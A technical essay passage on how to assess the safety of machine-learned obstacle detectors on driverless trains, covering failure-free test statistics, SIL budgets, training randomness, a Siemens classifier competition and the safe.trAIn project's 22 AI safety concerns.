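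A detector with miss probability p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent encounters without a miss, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a supplier who has seen 3/p encounters and no misses can claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The same formula works for hours if p is a rate per hour. Abbott Risk Consulting's rule of claiming at most a third of the hours on record is a version of it.

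*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) cites 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and remarks that such totals are hard to accumulate. Each SIL covers a tenfold band of failure rates, and the hours needed depend on which edge of the band the supplier wants to demonstrate. The paper's two figures use different edges. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the lenient edge, which gives 300,000 hours for SIL 1. Analog Devices finds that the table in Annex D uses the strict edge, which gives 30 million hours for SIL 2. The table below extends that arithmetic to the other levels.

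| Level | Failure-free hours for the lenient edge, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for the strict edge, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300,000 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 3 million | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 30 million | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 300 million | 3 billion |

Braband and Schäbe's figure for SIL 1 is at the strict end of its range, and their figure for SIL 4 is at the lenient end. A supplier who compares the two would think SIL 4 needs 100 times as much evidence as SIL 1, when the real factor is 1,000.

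For the detector, the evidence depends on the number of encounters within those hours. Three million hours contain about 1,500 encounters, and 1,500 encounters without a miss support a miss probability below 0.2%. At one encounter per 2,000 hours, that corresponds to a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 range. Developers could stage 1,500 encounters on a test track instead of waiting for them to happen, which would take far less time. However, the staged encounters must match the operational profile, because a thousand approaches to the same dummy on a cloudy afternoon would reveal very little about how the detector performs in low sun.

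A learned component is also very unlikely to have a perfect record. A detector with a 1% miss probability would get through 1,500 encounters without a miss about three times in ten million attempts. Its developers therefore need the version of the formula that allows for failures, which Analog Devices also explains. If a network misses 80 of 10,000 people in its acceptance test, as in the earlier example, its measured miss rate is 0.8%, but the developers can claim with 95% confidence only that its true miss probability is below about 0.96%, just inside the 1% limit.

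Analog Devices reports that some engineers think a supplier should correct the cause of any systematic failure and start counting again from zero. For a network, this means retraining, which produces different software, so the old record no longer applies. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount, and that confidence can return only after the program has run for a long time without a failure caused by the correction.

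The method also assumes that someone notices every failure. When a relay fails, a maintainer will usually find it. But if a driverless train fails to detect a person who then steps off the track, there is no collision and perhaps no record. The log may show no missed detections only because nobody compared it with what was on the line. The operator would need a second source of information, such as people reviewing the recordings, to use the operating hours as evidence.

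Even with perfect records, tests alone cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, but also recognises that it is very difficult to demonstrate such levels that way.

### Carrying a probability to another railway

A measured miss probability is useful to an operator only if it still holds on the operator's own line. Schäbe gives two conditions for applying a probability in new circumstances: a probability must exist there, and it must not have changed. He writes only about hardware, but the conditions also fit a network well.

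His example of a changed probability is mechanical load. A part that carries more load in use than it did in the laboratory still has a probability of failure, but a different one. Moving to the line with more low sun is the same kind of change, and the operator can deal with it by measuring the new share of low-sun encounters.

Schäbe's examples of cases where a failure probability no longer exists are more drastic. Equipment with no protection against the high voltage of a railway's traction supply will fail at once, whatever its failure rate was in the laboratory, though one could object that certain failure is just a probability of one. His other example, a hacker, makes the point better. Someone who has found part of a network's failure region can place a suitably painted object on the track whenever they like, so such inputs have no stable frequency for a supplier to measure.

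Probabilistic models of systematic failure already existed for software in 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini reviewed an extensive literature of them. Schäbe's further claim, that no one has ever described systematic failures with such models because no one knows how, is therefore wrong for software, though it may be true of the hardware failures he discusses.

Ladkin insists that the new profile must be identical to the old one and gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. When a particular combination of inputs switches the mode on, the software stops performing its critical function. The operating records look excellent because they contain no such combination. If the combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same.

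A small mismatch matters more when the claimed failure rate is lower. Suppose 0.1% of encounters on a new line are of a kind new to the detector, and it misses all of them. A miss probability of 1% rises to about 1.1%, which hardly matters. But if the supplier had claimed one miss in 100,000 encounters, the true rate would be about a hundred times the claimed one. Ladkin's strict rule makes sense for the very low failure rates he has in mind, but an operator whose detector misses 1% of obstacles can be less strict.

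Ladkin goes further in his discussion of an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours. Its exact sequence of inputs between start-up and shutdown will almost never repeat, and he concludes that the figures hold only if the same sparse set of sequences occurs again. This seems too strict, because no two approaches produce identical pictures and so no camera system could ever qualify. The statistics require past and future inputs to come from the same distribution, just as a pollster needs to draw the sample from the people who will vote but doesn't need to interview them all.

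That is still difficult to show, because the operator may not know which features of the inputs to compare. Ladkin describes software whose developer was sure it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A railway that has never recorded the angle of the sun could likewise overlook its effect on the network.

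### Randomness in training

Braband and Schäbe find the randomness in training instead, which they regard as a form of statistical estimation, like fitting a line to a set of points. On this view, the learned parameters are random values, so the network's decisions are also random and some will be wrong. They conclude that the network has a failure probability and should receive part of the allowance for random failures.

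Miss probability does vary from one trained network to another, but this variation comes from training and ends when the developers freeze the network. Suppose they train ten networks on different samples of pictures and from different random starting weights. The ten might have miss probabilities between 0.7% and 1.4%. The developers install one of them. Its weights came about partly by chance, but from then on they are as fixed as the text of a program.

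Misses in service don't depend on how much the network varies between training runs. Even if every run produced the same weights, the network would still miss people whenever the trains met inputs in its failure region. There would be no misses if every run produced a different network but none of them had a failure region.

Mixing up the two sources can lead readers to misinterpret a statistical guarantee. Kaindl and Kramer propose using generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on its training data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true error is no more than the measured error plus a margin. If δ is 5%, the method gives a valid bound at least 95% of the time when developers repeat it with fresh training data. This does not mean that the bound holds for 95% of encounters. For one frozen network on one railway, the bound is either true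 or false. Kaindl and Kramer concede that the bounds available for deep networks in 2020 were orders of magnitude away from the measured errors. They also concede that adding extra difficult cases to the training data may break the assumption that training and test data follow the same distribution.

The distinction matters for a fleet of 100 trains. Each train has its own camera chips, so a few weak chips affect only a few trains, and the average across the fleet is fairly predictable. But every train carries the same network from the same training run. If that run happened to produce a miss probability of 1.4% when 0.7% was possible, every train will miss twice as many obstacles as it would have at 0.7%, and adding trains will not lower the average miss rate.

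## Should misclassifications be charged to the random-failure budget?

Suppose the duty holder tolerates just under 10⁻⁵ unsafe failures per hour from the obstacle detector, the highest rate in the SIL 1 band. The network in the earlier example misses 1% of obstacles, which comes to 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, or about half the budget. The supplier can subtract these misses from the budget before designing the hardware, or leave them out of the calculation, as engineers usually do with software bugs.

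Jens Braband of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the certification company TÜV Rheinland argued in 2020 that misclassifications should count against the random-failure budget. In their proposal, the neural network and the hardware share that budget, so the hardware must be more reliable if the network misclassifies more often.

### Why a trained model would need a share

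They use fitting a line to points as an analogy for training, and show how it can go wrong with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The relevant statistical measures match to two decimal places across all four, so an engineer who looked only at those figures would approve them all. But a straight line suits only the first. The second follows a curve, one stray point tilts the line in the third, and a single distant point determines the slope in the fourth.

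An assessor therefore has to ask whether the network is the right kind of model, whether the data resemble conditions in service, and how the developers handled outliers and measured the fit. On the first question, Braband and Schäbe cite a theorem that a network with one hidden layer and enough nodes can approximate any continuous function. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and it doesn't give the probability of a miss.

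They also hold that developers must either classify every training example correctly or be able to calculate the error probability well, since one misclassified example may represent a whole region of similar inputs. Classifying every training example correctly is weak evidence, because a large network can memorise its training images and still misclassify new ones, so developers are left with calculating the error probability.

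A table in IEC 61508 marks artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry concerns artificial intelligence that corrects faults in a running control system, not a network that performs the function itself. They do take a requirement of predictability from the standard. Systematic failures must be rare enough to neglect, and random failures must be infrequent enough to tolerate. They argue that a network can be predictable only statistically, so its errors should count as random failures.

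Kaiser, Griessl and colleagues (2022) likewise reject the assumption that software has only systematic faults, citing the "probabilistic nature of deep learning". Their paper, *VEDLIoT*, comes from a European research project with Siemens among its partners.

Both papers mistakenly attribute the randomness to the frozen network instead of to the inputs it will meet, but the case for deducting misclassifications from the random-failure budget does not depend on this mistake. A tolerable functional failure rate limits the unsafe failures of the whole function, whatever causes them. A supplier who has measured 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour and leaves them out of the total is reporting a figure known to be too low. Conventional suppliers have a better excuse for leaving out their bugs, because they expect them to be rare and have not measured them.

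### A safety case in two parts

Braband and Schäbe (2022), in *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications*, turned the proposal into a plan for a safety case. The first part covers the computer and the program that runs the network. The supplier shows in the usual way that both meet the required SIL and failure rate, and may have to include the tools that calculated the weights. They expect this part to be fairly easy, because the program only has to evaluate a relatively simple formula.

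The second part covers the network's decisions, which receive their own share of the tolerable rate. It includes errors where the computer multiplies correctly but the weights still cause it to classify a crouching person as clear track. A programming mistake that makes the computer multiply the wrong two numbers belongs to the first part. The first part is easy because it leaves out the weights, which determine nearly everything the detector does.

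The 2022 paper also concedes that the network's errors could be considered systematic, because they recur on the same inputs and probably on similar ones. Braband and Schäbe ask whether a railway may put a system into service when it is known to fail on certain inputs, and consider two ways to avoid this.

One option is to exclude the misclassified inputs, and inputs close to them, from use. That might work for a sensor with a known weak range, but an operator can't prevent people from crouching on the track at dusk. The other is to require validation without errors, which Braband and Schäbe think would cause trouble as soon as an error turned up in trial running. This would also make small tests easier to pass than large ones. A detector that misses 1% of obstacles has a 61% chance of passing a test of 50 encounters and less than a 1% chance of passing one of 500. Braband and Schäbe conclude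 that railways will probably have to tolerate some errors and the resulting hazard rate.

They suggest measuring that rate by running the frozen network in an idle mode, where it makes no decisions, and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. By the usual rule for failure-free records, *n* representative cases without a mistake support an upper limit of 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so a claim of at most one miss in 1,000 needs 3,000 encounters without a miss. At one encounter per 2,000 hours, 100 trains running day and night would take nearly seven years to collect them.

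The paper discusses enlarging the sample by drawing repeatedly from the same recordings, simulating from a fitted model, or cutting up sensor sequences and recombining the pieces. Braband and Schäbe warn that redrawing the original data yields little new knowledge. If developers turned 1,500 recorded approaches into 150,000 by shuffling, the formula would give a limit a hundred times lower, even though the data included no new people. Braband and Schäbe still think the statistical route is feasible where a supplier can collect data automatically, but only for low levels such as SIL 1.

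Both papers mention λ_AI, a quantity resembling a hazard rate that H. Putzer proposed in a 2019 talk to a functional-safety meeting of DKE, the German electrotechnical standards body. Braband and Schäbe object that he did not define it precisely. A precise definition would have to specify which errors count, per what unit, and under which conditions of use. Without one, λ_AI could mean either the detector's 360 errors an hour, counted by frame, or its 0.000005 missed obstacles an hour.

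### The left/right classifier

Braband and Schäbe work through a toy example in their 2020 paper. A system uses a single sensor reading to decide whether an object belongs to a "left" or a "right" group. The readings from each group follow a normal distribution. The system answers "left" if the reading is at or below a threshold and "right" otherwise.

Suppose the left group represents obstacles and the right group represents clear track. A miss is then an obstacle whose reading falls above the threshold, and its probability, α, is the area under the left group's bell curve above the threshold. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

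They take their limit from the IEC 61508 scale for functions that act on demand, where a SIL 1 function may fail in at most one demand in ten. They give half of this 0.1 to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's half again:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

The γ accounts for the uncertainty of learning from a limited sample. The developers have only some measured examples of the left group, so they replace the measured average and spread with pessimistic values. Each replacement has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, so the two together contribute 2γ.

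If the developers knew the true average and spread, a threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the average would give α = 0.025. If they estimated both from 100 examples, the true average may be up to 0.23 measured standard deviations higher than the measured average, and the true spread may be up to 1.19 times the measured spread. The threshold therefore rises to 0.23 + 1.96 × 1.19, or about 2.56, measured standard deviations above the measured average.

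For SIL 4, Braband and Schäbe give only the overall limit of 0.0001 and leave the calculation to the reader. The table divides that limit in the same proportions. Its last row does not use the bell curve. It gives the number of test obstacles the detector would have to find without a miss to support the same α, allowing the same total probability 2γ that the claim is wrong.

| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
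| Limit per demand | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Algorithm's half | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| α | 0.025 | 0.000025 |
| γ | 0.0125 | 0.0000125 |
| Threshold with known parameters, in standard deviations | 1.96 | 4.06 |
| Threshold learned from 100 examples, in standard deviations | 2.56 | 6.13 |
| Tests without a miss, if nobody assumes a bell curve | 146 | about 424,000 |

Anyone repeating the calculation should follow the paper's text, not its printed formula. The text specifies the upper limit of the left group's average, which is the cautious choice, but the formula subtracts the margin instead of adding it. Using the formula would put the thresholds at 2.10 and 5.25, too close to the obstacles.

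The extra distance causes more false alarms. If clear-track readings have the same spread as obstacle readings but are centred eight standard deviations higher, a threshold of 4.06 would stop the train on about one clear-track reading in 25,000. A threshold of 6.13 would stop it on one in 33, and the increase is due entirely to learning from only 100 examples.

α and γ also describe different misfortunes, although the equation adds them. α is a share of obstacles. γ is the chance that the developers' estimate was wrong from the start. Braband and Schäbe note that treating γ as a failure probability requires a Bayesian reading, in which probability expresses a degree of belief. The sum is then a fair limit for the next encounter, though it hides the fact that a wrong estimate affects the whole fleet.

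### What the bell curve contributes

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on assuming a normal distribution. With that assumption, 100 examples replace 146 tests for SIL 1, a small reduction, but about 424,000 tests for SIL 4. A sample of 100 contains no information about events that happen once in 40,000 times. That information comes from the assumption, which fixes the shape of the curve far beyond the last measured point.

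Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 belongs to a different population, perhaps people in reflective rain capes, and always gives a reading that looks like clear track. There is a 90% chance that none of them is among the 100 examples. If so, the learned bell curve looks perfect and the calculated miss rate is one in 40,000, but the detector misses at least one obstacle in 1,000.

A smoother departure from the normal distribution can also raise the error rate. Student's *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom has a similar symmetrical shape but heavier tails, and 100 points may not be enough to tell the two apart. With the same average and standard deviation, it puts about one obstacle in 600 beyond 4.06 standard deviations. Even the cautious threshold of 6.13 would let through about one in 3,900, which is about ten times the intended rate.

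Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes the true model is known, and they say a real supplier would have to justify the distribution. For camera images, that justification is the hard part of the safety case, because each image has millions of pixel values and there is no agreed distribution of what people on railway lines look like.

### From demands to hours

The example doesn't apply directly to railway calculations because the railway standards set limits per hour. The next table gives the network's half of each SIL's most lenient limit, first on the IEC 61508 scale and then on the railway scale, assuming one encounter per 2,000 hours.

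| Level | Half the IEC 61508 limit per demand | Half the railway limit, converted to encounters |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 miss in 20 | 1 miss in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

On this line, the railway scale is five times as strict. A supplier who copied the 0.05 from the example would deliver a detector with 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ misses per hour, too many to meet any SIL. On a line with one obstacle every 10,000 hours, the two columns would match.

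If the detector had to meet the SIL 3 target of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour from the first worked example, the network's half of that rate would allow one miss in 20,000 encounters.

### The student competition

Braband and Schäbe ended their 2020 paper by asking for a safety argument for a classifier that sorts points on a plane into two classes. They remarked that if nobody could provide one, at least some kinds of artificial intelligence would be unusable for safety functions. The following year, Siemens Mobility turned this challenge into a competition for university students, with 10,000 euros in prize money. The company wrote in its call for entries, *Artificial Intelligence Dependability Assessment* (2021), that nobody had yet certified a machine-learning application to make safety decisions on its own.

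Siemens described the task as a game between an assessor and a safety expert. The assessor secretly chooses a region of a square and a probability distribution over the square, then draws points from the distribution. Points inside the region are red and the others are green, as on a railway signal. The expert receives the coloured points, trains a classifier, and must give an upper limit on the probability that it misclassifies the next point. The expert must also justify the limit and state every assumption. Calling a red point green is dangerous, whereas calling a green point red only stops a train unnecessarily.

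The data lacked much of what makes railway pictures hard to classify. The points had two coordinates, all the labels were correct, the classes did not overlap, and new points came from the same distribution as the old ones. The target was one dangerous error in 1,000. Siemens thought this might be enough for safety-related uses but was far too weak for safety-critical ones. With one encounter every 2,000 hours, this error rate would take up half of the SIL 2 budget.

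Teams of up to three students submitted 32 entries from 18 universities in 15 countries, using nearly every known type of model, from classical statistics to neural networks. Each team worked on three data sets. The finalists then received new points without colours, so the organisers could compare the predicted errors with the real ones.

No team produced a theoretical argument that met the target. In more than half of cases, the classifier did worse on the fresh points than its own team had predicted. A few teams reached the target in practice or came very close, but some of them only by stopping far too many trains. The jury awarded three first prizes and five second prizes for originality, balance between safety and availability, and practical results. Siemens kept secret how the data was generated because the problem remained unsolved.

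The arguments in two entries fell far short. In one, a team from RWTH Aachen University trained a network with extra penalties for dangerous errors and made it choose the safer colour whenever it was unsure. The project description, which survives in Ecosyste.ms' *Siemens Mobility’s AI Dependability Assessment Challenge*, gives limits of 15.23%, 8.63% and 5.45% for the error rates on the three data sets, and describes these limits as reliable but not guaranteed. Even the lowest limit is more than 50 times the target.

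In *dependable classification*, their entry from Graz University of Technology, Deutschmann and Timpl proved that, for particular points, a small shift in the coordinates could not change the network's classification. This is useful against sensor noise, but the classification can be wrong both before and after the shift, so the proof doesn't limit how often the network errs.

The result shows more about the limits of small samples than about machine learning. The German account of the results gives the size of the data sets as 1,000 to 50,000 points, while the English translation printed beside it gives 1,000 to 10,000. With 1,000 points, no test can demonstrate the target on its own, because even a perfect score on all of them supports a limit no lower than 0.3%. With 10,000, a team could have set aside 3,000 points for testing and claimed 0.1% if the classifier made no dangerous errors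 on them, but this would have used nearly a third of its data. With 50,000, it could easily have spared 3,000. The failure on the largest data set is therefore more surprising if the German figure is correct.

The organisers had left the confidence level open, and many teams chose levels well above 95%, which made their limits looser. Nearly all of them also avoided extra assumptions, even where the points plainly looked evenly spread. Assuming even spacing would have helped. If 10,000 points lie evenly over a square with sides of length 1, neighbours are roughly 0.01 apart, so a border of length 1 between the colours leaves a strip of about 1% of the square in doubt. A classifier that calls this whole strip red will make very few dangerous errors and stop about 1% of trains needlessly, as long as the border doesn't wriggle between the points, which is another assumption that would have to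 be defended.

### Error bounds and the square root

Several teams relied on statistical learning theory, which limits the error of a trained classifier without any assumption about the shape of the data. Its classical bounds have roughly this form:

true error ≤ observed error + *c* × √((*S* + ln(1/δ)) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of examples, *S* grows with the complexity of the model, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is false, and *c* is a constant that depends on the theorem. A network with many weights can fit almost any data, so its *S* is large and the bound is loose.

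Because of the square root, developers need a hundred times as many examples to shrink the second term tenfold. The organisers concluded that meeting high safety requirements looked hopeless without further assumptions.

That conclusion depends too much on one kind of bound. If the developers test the finished classifier on examples they never used in training, they don't need the complexity term. If the classifier also makes no errors in the test, the limit of 3/*n* applies, which is inversely proportional to the sample size. The table compares this limit with a square-root bound at 95% confidence. The middle column uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard square-root bound, for a finished classifier, so *S* is zero.

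| Test examples, no errors | Limit from the square-root bound | Limit from 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.03% |
| 50,000 | 0.55% | 0.006% |
| 1.5 million | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

The square-root bound needs 1.5 million examples to reach the competition's target, and the direct test needs 3,000. The direct test still works if the classifier makes a few errors. For example, 25 dangerous errors in 50,000 tests support an upper limit of about 0.07% on the dangerous error rate.

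Direct testing still requires a very large sample at the high integrity levels. To demonstrate a rate of one miss in 100,000 encounters, the network's half of the most lenient SIL 4 budget, testers need 300,000 encounters without a miss. For such targets, Braband and Schäbe (2022) want an analytical model of the process that generates the data. They cite data transmission, where engineers assume, for instance, that each bit flips with the same fixed probability, and from this calculate the chance that a corrupted message goes undetected. No real cable behaves exactly like that, but the standards specify when engineers may use the model and with what values.

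They expect this to be easier for sensor data with a physical structure, and for methods with provable properties, such as support vector machines, which separate classes with the widest possible margin. A laser scanner's distance error might suit such a model, but no comparable formula describes how people dress, fall and crouch on a railway line.

In 2020, Kaindl and Kramer proposed using generalisation bounds directly in the hazard calculation. Developers would train the network, calculate a bound, and repeat the process with more data if the bound was too high. Kaindl and Kramer expect this to be safer than using the measured error alone, because the bound includes a margin.

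If each bound has a 5% chance of being false and the developers try ten versions, the chance that at least one bound is false can reach 40%, and the version that passes may be one whose bound is false. Developers can avoid this by keeping a final test set that they use only once. Kaindl and Kramer also cite a large comparison of complexity measures, some of which tracked how well networks performed on new data. Such a measure helps developers choose between two networks, but they can't use it in a safety case to show how many obstacles either will miss.

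### Later calculations for trains and other vehicles

Researchers have since attempted complete calculations for realistic systems. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) covers freight trains that run without staff on board. It combines statistical tests of the detector with stochastic model checking, which explores the possible states of a system model to calculate the probability of reaching a hazardous one. The result can then be compared with a tolerable hazard rate, as a hardware figure would be. The paper restricts the design to 120 km/h because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection at higher speeds.

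*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) includes a learned component's errors in the fault tree of a camera-based emergency braking system. Failing to confirm a sign that is there and confirming one that is not together form a basic event, one of the lowest entries in the tree. The paper states that this event stands for insufficient performance "rather than a hardware random failure". Other hardware failures have a separate entry.

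A supplier can count the network's misses toward the tolerable rate without calling them random, by listing them on a separate line from hardware failures. This is better than Braband and Schäbe's single line, although the total is the same. If an operator finds twice as many unsafe failures as the safety case predicted, the operator can't tell from a single line whether to replace cameras or retrain the network. Separate lines also keep anyone from applying hardware methods, such as more frequent maintenance tests, to the network's error rate, which those methods can't change.

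### A rate that belongs to one railway

A miss rate depends on the operational profile as well as the device, although a figure in a fault tree looks like a property of the device alone. If a supplier's data sheet gives "5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour", that rate reflects conditions on the first line in the low-sun example as much as the detector.

Braband and Schäbe would restrict the conditions of use, much as engineers state a temperature range for hardware. In their 2020 paper, they require all copies of the system to work in similar environments and suggest binding rules on where operators may use it. In their 2022 paper, they add that the environment must not change. No railway could meet that last requirement literally, because vegetation grows and people's clothing changes. A workable rule would list the conditions that affect the miss probability and how often each is assumed to occur, and require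 the operator to check them.

Such checks can matter even when conditions differ only slightly. If low sun occurs in 2% of encounters on the first line instead of 1%, the miss probability rises from 1% to 1.8%. The network's misses then use 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly the entire SIL 1 allowance, leaving almost nothing for hardware failures.

The operator can also stop relying on the detector in bad conditions. Kaindl and Kramer suggest borrowing the "applicability domain" from chemical risk assessment, which is the range of inputs within which a model has been shown to work. Outside that range, the classifier abstains. Suppose a monitor recognises 95% of low-sun encounters and slows the train enough to remove the danger. The miss probability falls from 1% to about 0.24% on the first line and from 4.2% to 0.39% on the second, so a figure measured on one line is also a better guide to the other.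 The drawback is that trains run slowly whenever the sun is low.

Monitoring works well for low sun because the condition can be predicted from a calendar and a compass bearing, but it does not help with a weakness that nobody has identified. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) raise this problem in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, arguing that purely statistical measures of performance can overlook rare situations in which the function consistently performs poorly. They developed their own method, SACRED, with a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin in mind.

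A random-failure budget limits only the total miss probability, regardless of which encounters are missed. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person in a wheelchair, and the network misses every one of them. These cases add only 0.1 percentage points to the miss probability, so a detector with a 1% limit may still pass. Yet this network would never stop the train for a wheelchair user, whereas a failing chip endangers everyone on the track equally. The supplier should therefore set a limit for each important kind of encounter as well as for the average, which requires much more testing. Showing a miss probability below 1% for wheelchair users alone takes about 300 staged approaches without a miss.

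Braband and Schäbe saw only two ways to avoid an extensive assessment of the model. A railway can use the network where its errors have no critical consequences, or it can add a simpler conventional system that blocks dangerous decisions. In CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?*, a study for the International Union of Railways, safety depends entirely on the second option.

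## Should they be treated as systematic faults and left to process rigour?

A supplier could treat the obstacle detector's network like conventional software, relying on rigorous development to control its errors and calculating a failure rate only for the hardware. The supplier would then attribute a failure to detect a person to a gap in the training data, a wrong label, an unsuitable model or an incomplete specification, and would have to find and remove such causes before the trains ran.

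Medical software provides clear examples of errors with causes of this kind. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues, 2022) lists a skin-cancer detector that could be influenced by surgeons' markings on the skin, and a hip-fracture detector that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital procedures, almost regardless of the X-ray. Nothing had broken in either system, and each would repeat its mistakes on similar patients unless its data or design changed.

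Petersen and colleagues compare biased data and fragile models to ordinary software bugs. Because IEC 61508 generally assumes that software faults are systematic, they infer that all the faults of a learned component would be systematic too. They note that the standard does not explicitly address machine learning.

The main railway work that takes this approach comes from safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) write in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* that artificial intelligence introduces "new sources for systematic failures", and their method concentrates on those. Schnitzer and Kilian work for Siemens, while Braband, who wants to count the same errors towards the allowed rate of random failures, works for its railway subsidiary.

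The railway software firm CLEARSY (2026) also considers systematic errors possible as long as nobody knows by design what algorithm a trained network uses. It proposes a separate safety controller to check the network's results, and does not conclude that a better process will deal with the errors.

### The 22 concerns of safe.trAIn

Classical software rigour consists largely of rules for writing, reading and testing code. Instead, safe.trAIn drew up a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", properties of machine learning that may make a system less safe. For each concern, the developers work out what it means for their train and divide it into smaller goals. They then write requirements that can be verified as met or not met, and choose a measurement or review to supply the evidence. If a requirement is not met, they correct the problem and check again.

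Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report the project's progress in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The table groups the concerns by the evidence they describe.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Reviews, documents and established development practice | Inadequate specification of operating conditions; inadequate performance requirements; insufficient documentation; inappropriate transparency; untrustworthy data sources; missing data understanding; poor model design; integration issues |
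| Measurements on the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting of the data |
| Measurements on the trained network | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Tests on the target hardware or in the field | Hardware issues; operational data issues |
| No sufficient demonstration in the project | Gap between synthetic and real data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
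| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

Concept drift occurs when the things the network has to recognise change over time. Zeller and Schnitzer dismiss it because people will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train.

The four concerns without a sufficient demonstration are more serious. Unreliability in corner cases is close to the whole problem, since the person crouching at dusk is a corner case. Developers would need a way to find the corner cases in the specified operating conditions, and a monitor that reliably recognises scenes unlike anything in the training data. The project did not address uncertainty. There are published methods for dealing with data drift, a change over time in the images the network receives, but the project had not tried them on its train.

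Even where a method exists, someone may have to interpret its results. One of the project's data-quality tools draws three-dimensional histograms, and experts have to judge from these whether the data are good enough.

These concerns are matters for a controlled development process. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) describes one with nine stages of system engineering, four of data preparation and training, and six of safety work. The system and safety stages follow EN 50126-1, the first part of the railway system standard. Developers test the network by itself, then with the rest of the software in a simulator, and then on the real computer with real sensors. On the track, the network first runs in shadow mode, without controlling anything, and only later operates the train. An independent assessor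 reviews the safety case before the train enters service.

The operator then collects unfamiliar scenes, and the developers use them to train the next version. This suits a network whose data can never be complete, but it is hard to reconcile with railway practice. Suppliers update software only every few months or years because reassessment takes so long, and every retrained network is a new piece of software. Zeller and colleagues leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system.

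### From a wrong label to a piece of evidence

Schnitzer and colleagues apply the method to one train component, a track detector that marks every pixel belonging to the track. It learns from images in which people have marked those pixels. If one annotator marks only the metal rails and another marks the whole track structure, a network trained on both will learn an inconsistent definition of a track.

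Labelling errors can also be random or systematic. Networks tolerate scattered mistakes fairly well, but a mistake that annotators repeat can cause the network to learn the wrong pattern. The requirements therefore begin with written labelling guidelines and a test of whether the annotators know them. A human inspector reviews a fixed share of the labels, and a program flags suspicious ones for correction or removal.

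The developers also measure how much bad labels matter. They train the same type of network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately spoiled ones, and compare the two on a test set with accurate labels. The requirement is

|performance with accurate labels − performance with spoiled labels| ≤ ε,

where ε is a limit chosen beforehand. For the track detector, performance means the overlap between the marked and the true track, divided by the area that either covers. If both contain 1,000 pixels and share 900, the score is 900 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.82. The experiment concerns two specially trained networks, so the result carries over to the installed one only if its developers used the same training set-up.

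Unrepresentative data is a harder case than labels. It often arises because accidents are rare, so real pictures of them are scarce. Developers can fill the gap with synthetic pictures, for example from a simulator, but a network that performs well on simulated people may fail on real ones. Schnitzer and colleagues propose requiring that the network's average performance on real and synthetic pictures differ by no more than a set limit. They would also require the patterns of activity inside the network to be similar for both kinds of picture, because a network could reach the same score on both while processing them quite differently.

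A network can meet the performance requirement by doing equally badly on real and synthetic pictures, so developers need a separate requirement for the performance itself. The comparison also works only for scenes with real pictures, and developers need synthetic pictures mainly for scenes without them. If the simulator draws standing adults well and crouching children badly, a comparison based on standing adults won't reveal the problem. In 2025, Zeller and Schnitzer reported that the project had been unable to rule out this problem, and that they knew of no publication that had.

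The worked example uses letters for all its numerical limits, and a team of safety, AI and railway experts has to choose the values. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds can create false confidence when nobody knows how a component's score affects the safety of the train. For instance, there is no known way to convert a tolerance of 0.02 in the overlap score into collisions per hour.

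### What reviewers and testers can no longer do

Assessors trust a rigorous process for conventional software partly because other people can check the programmer's work. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe three such checks that do not work on a trained network. They take the analysis from Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), who compared machine learning with the aviation software standard DO-178C in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*.

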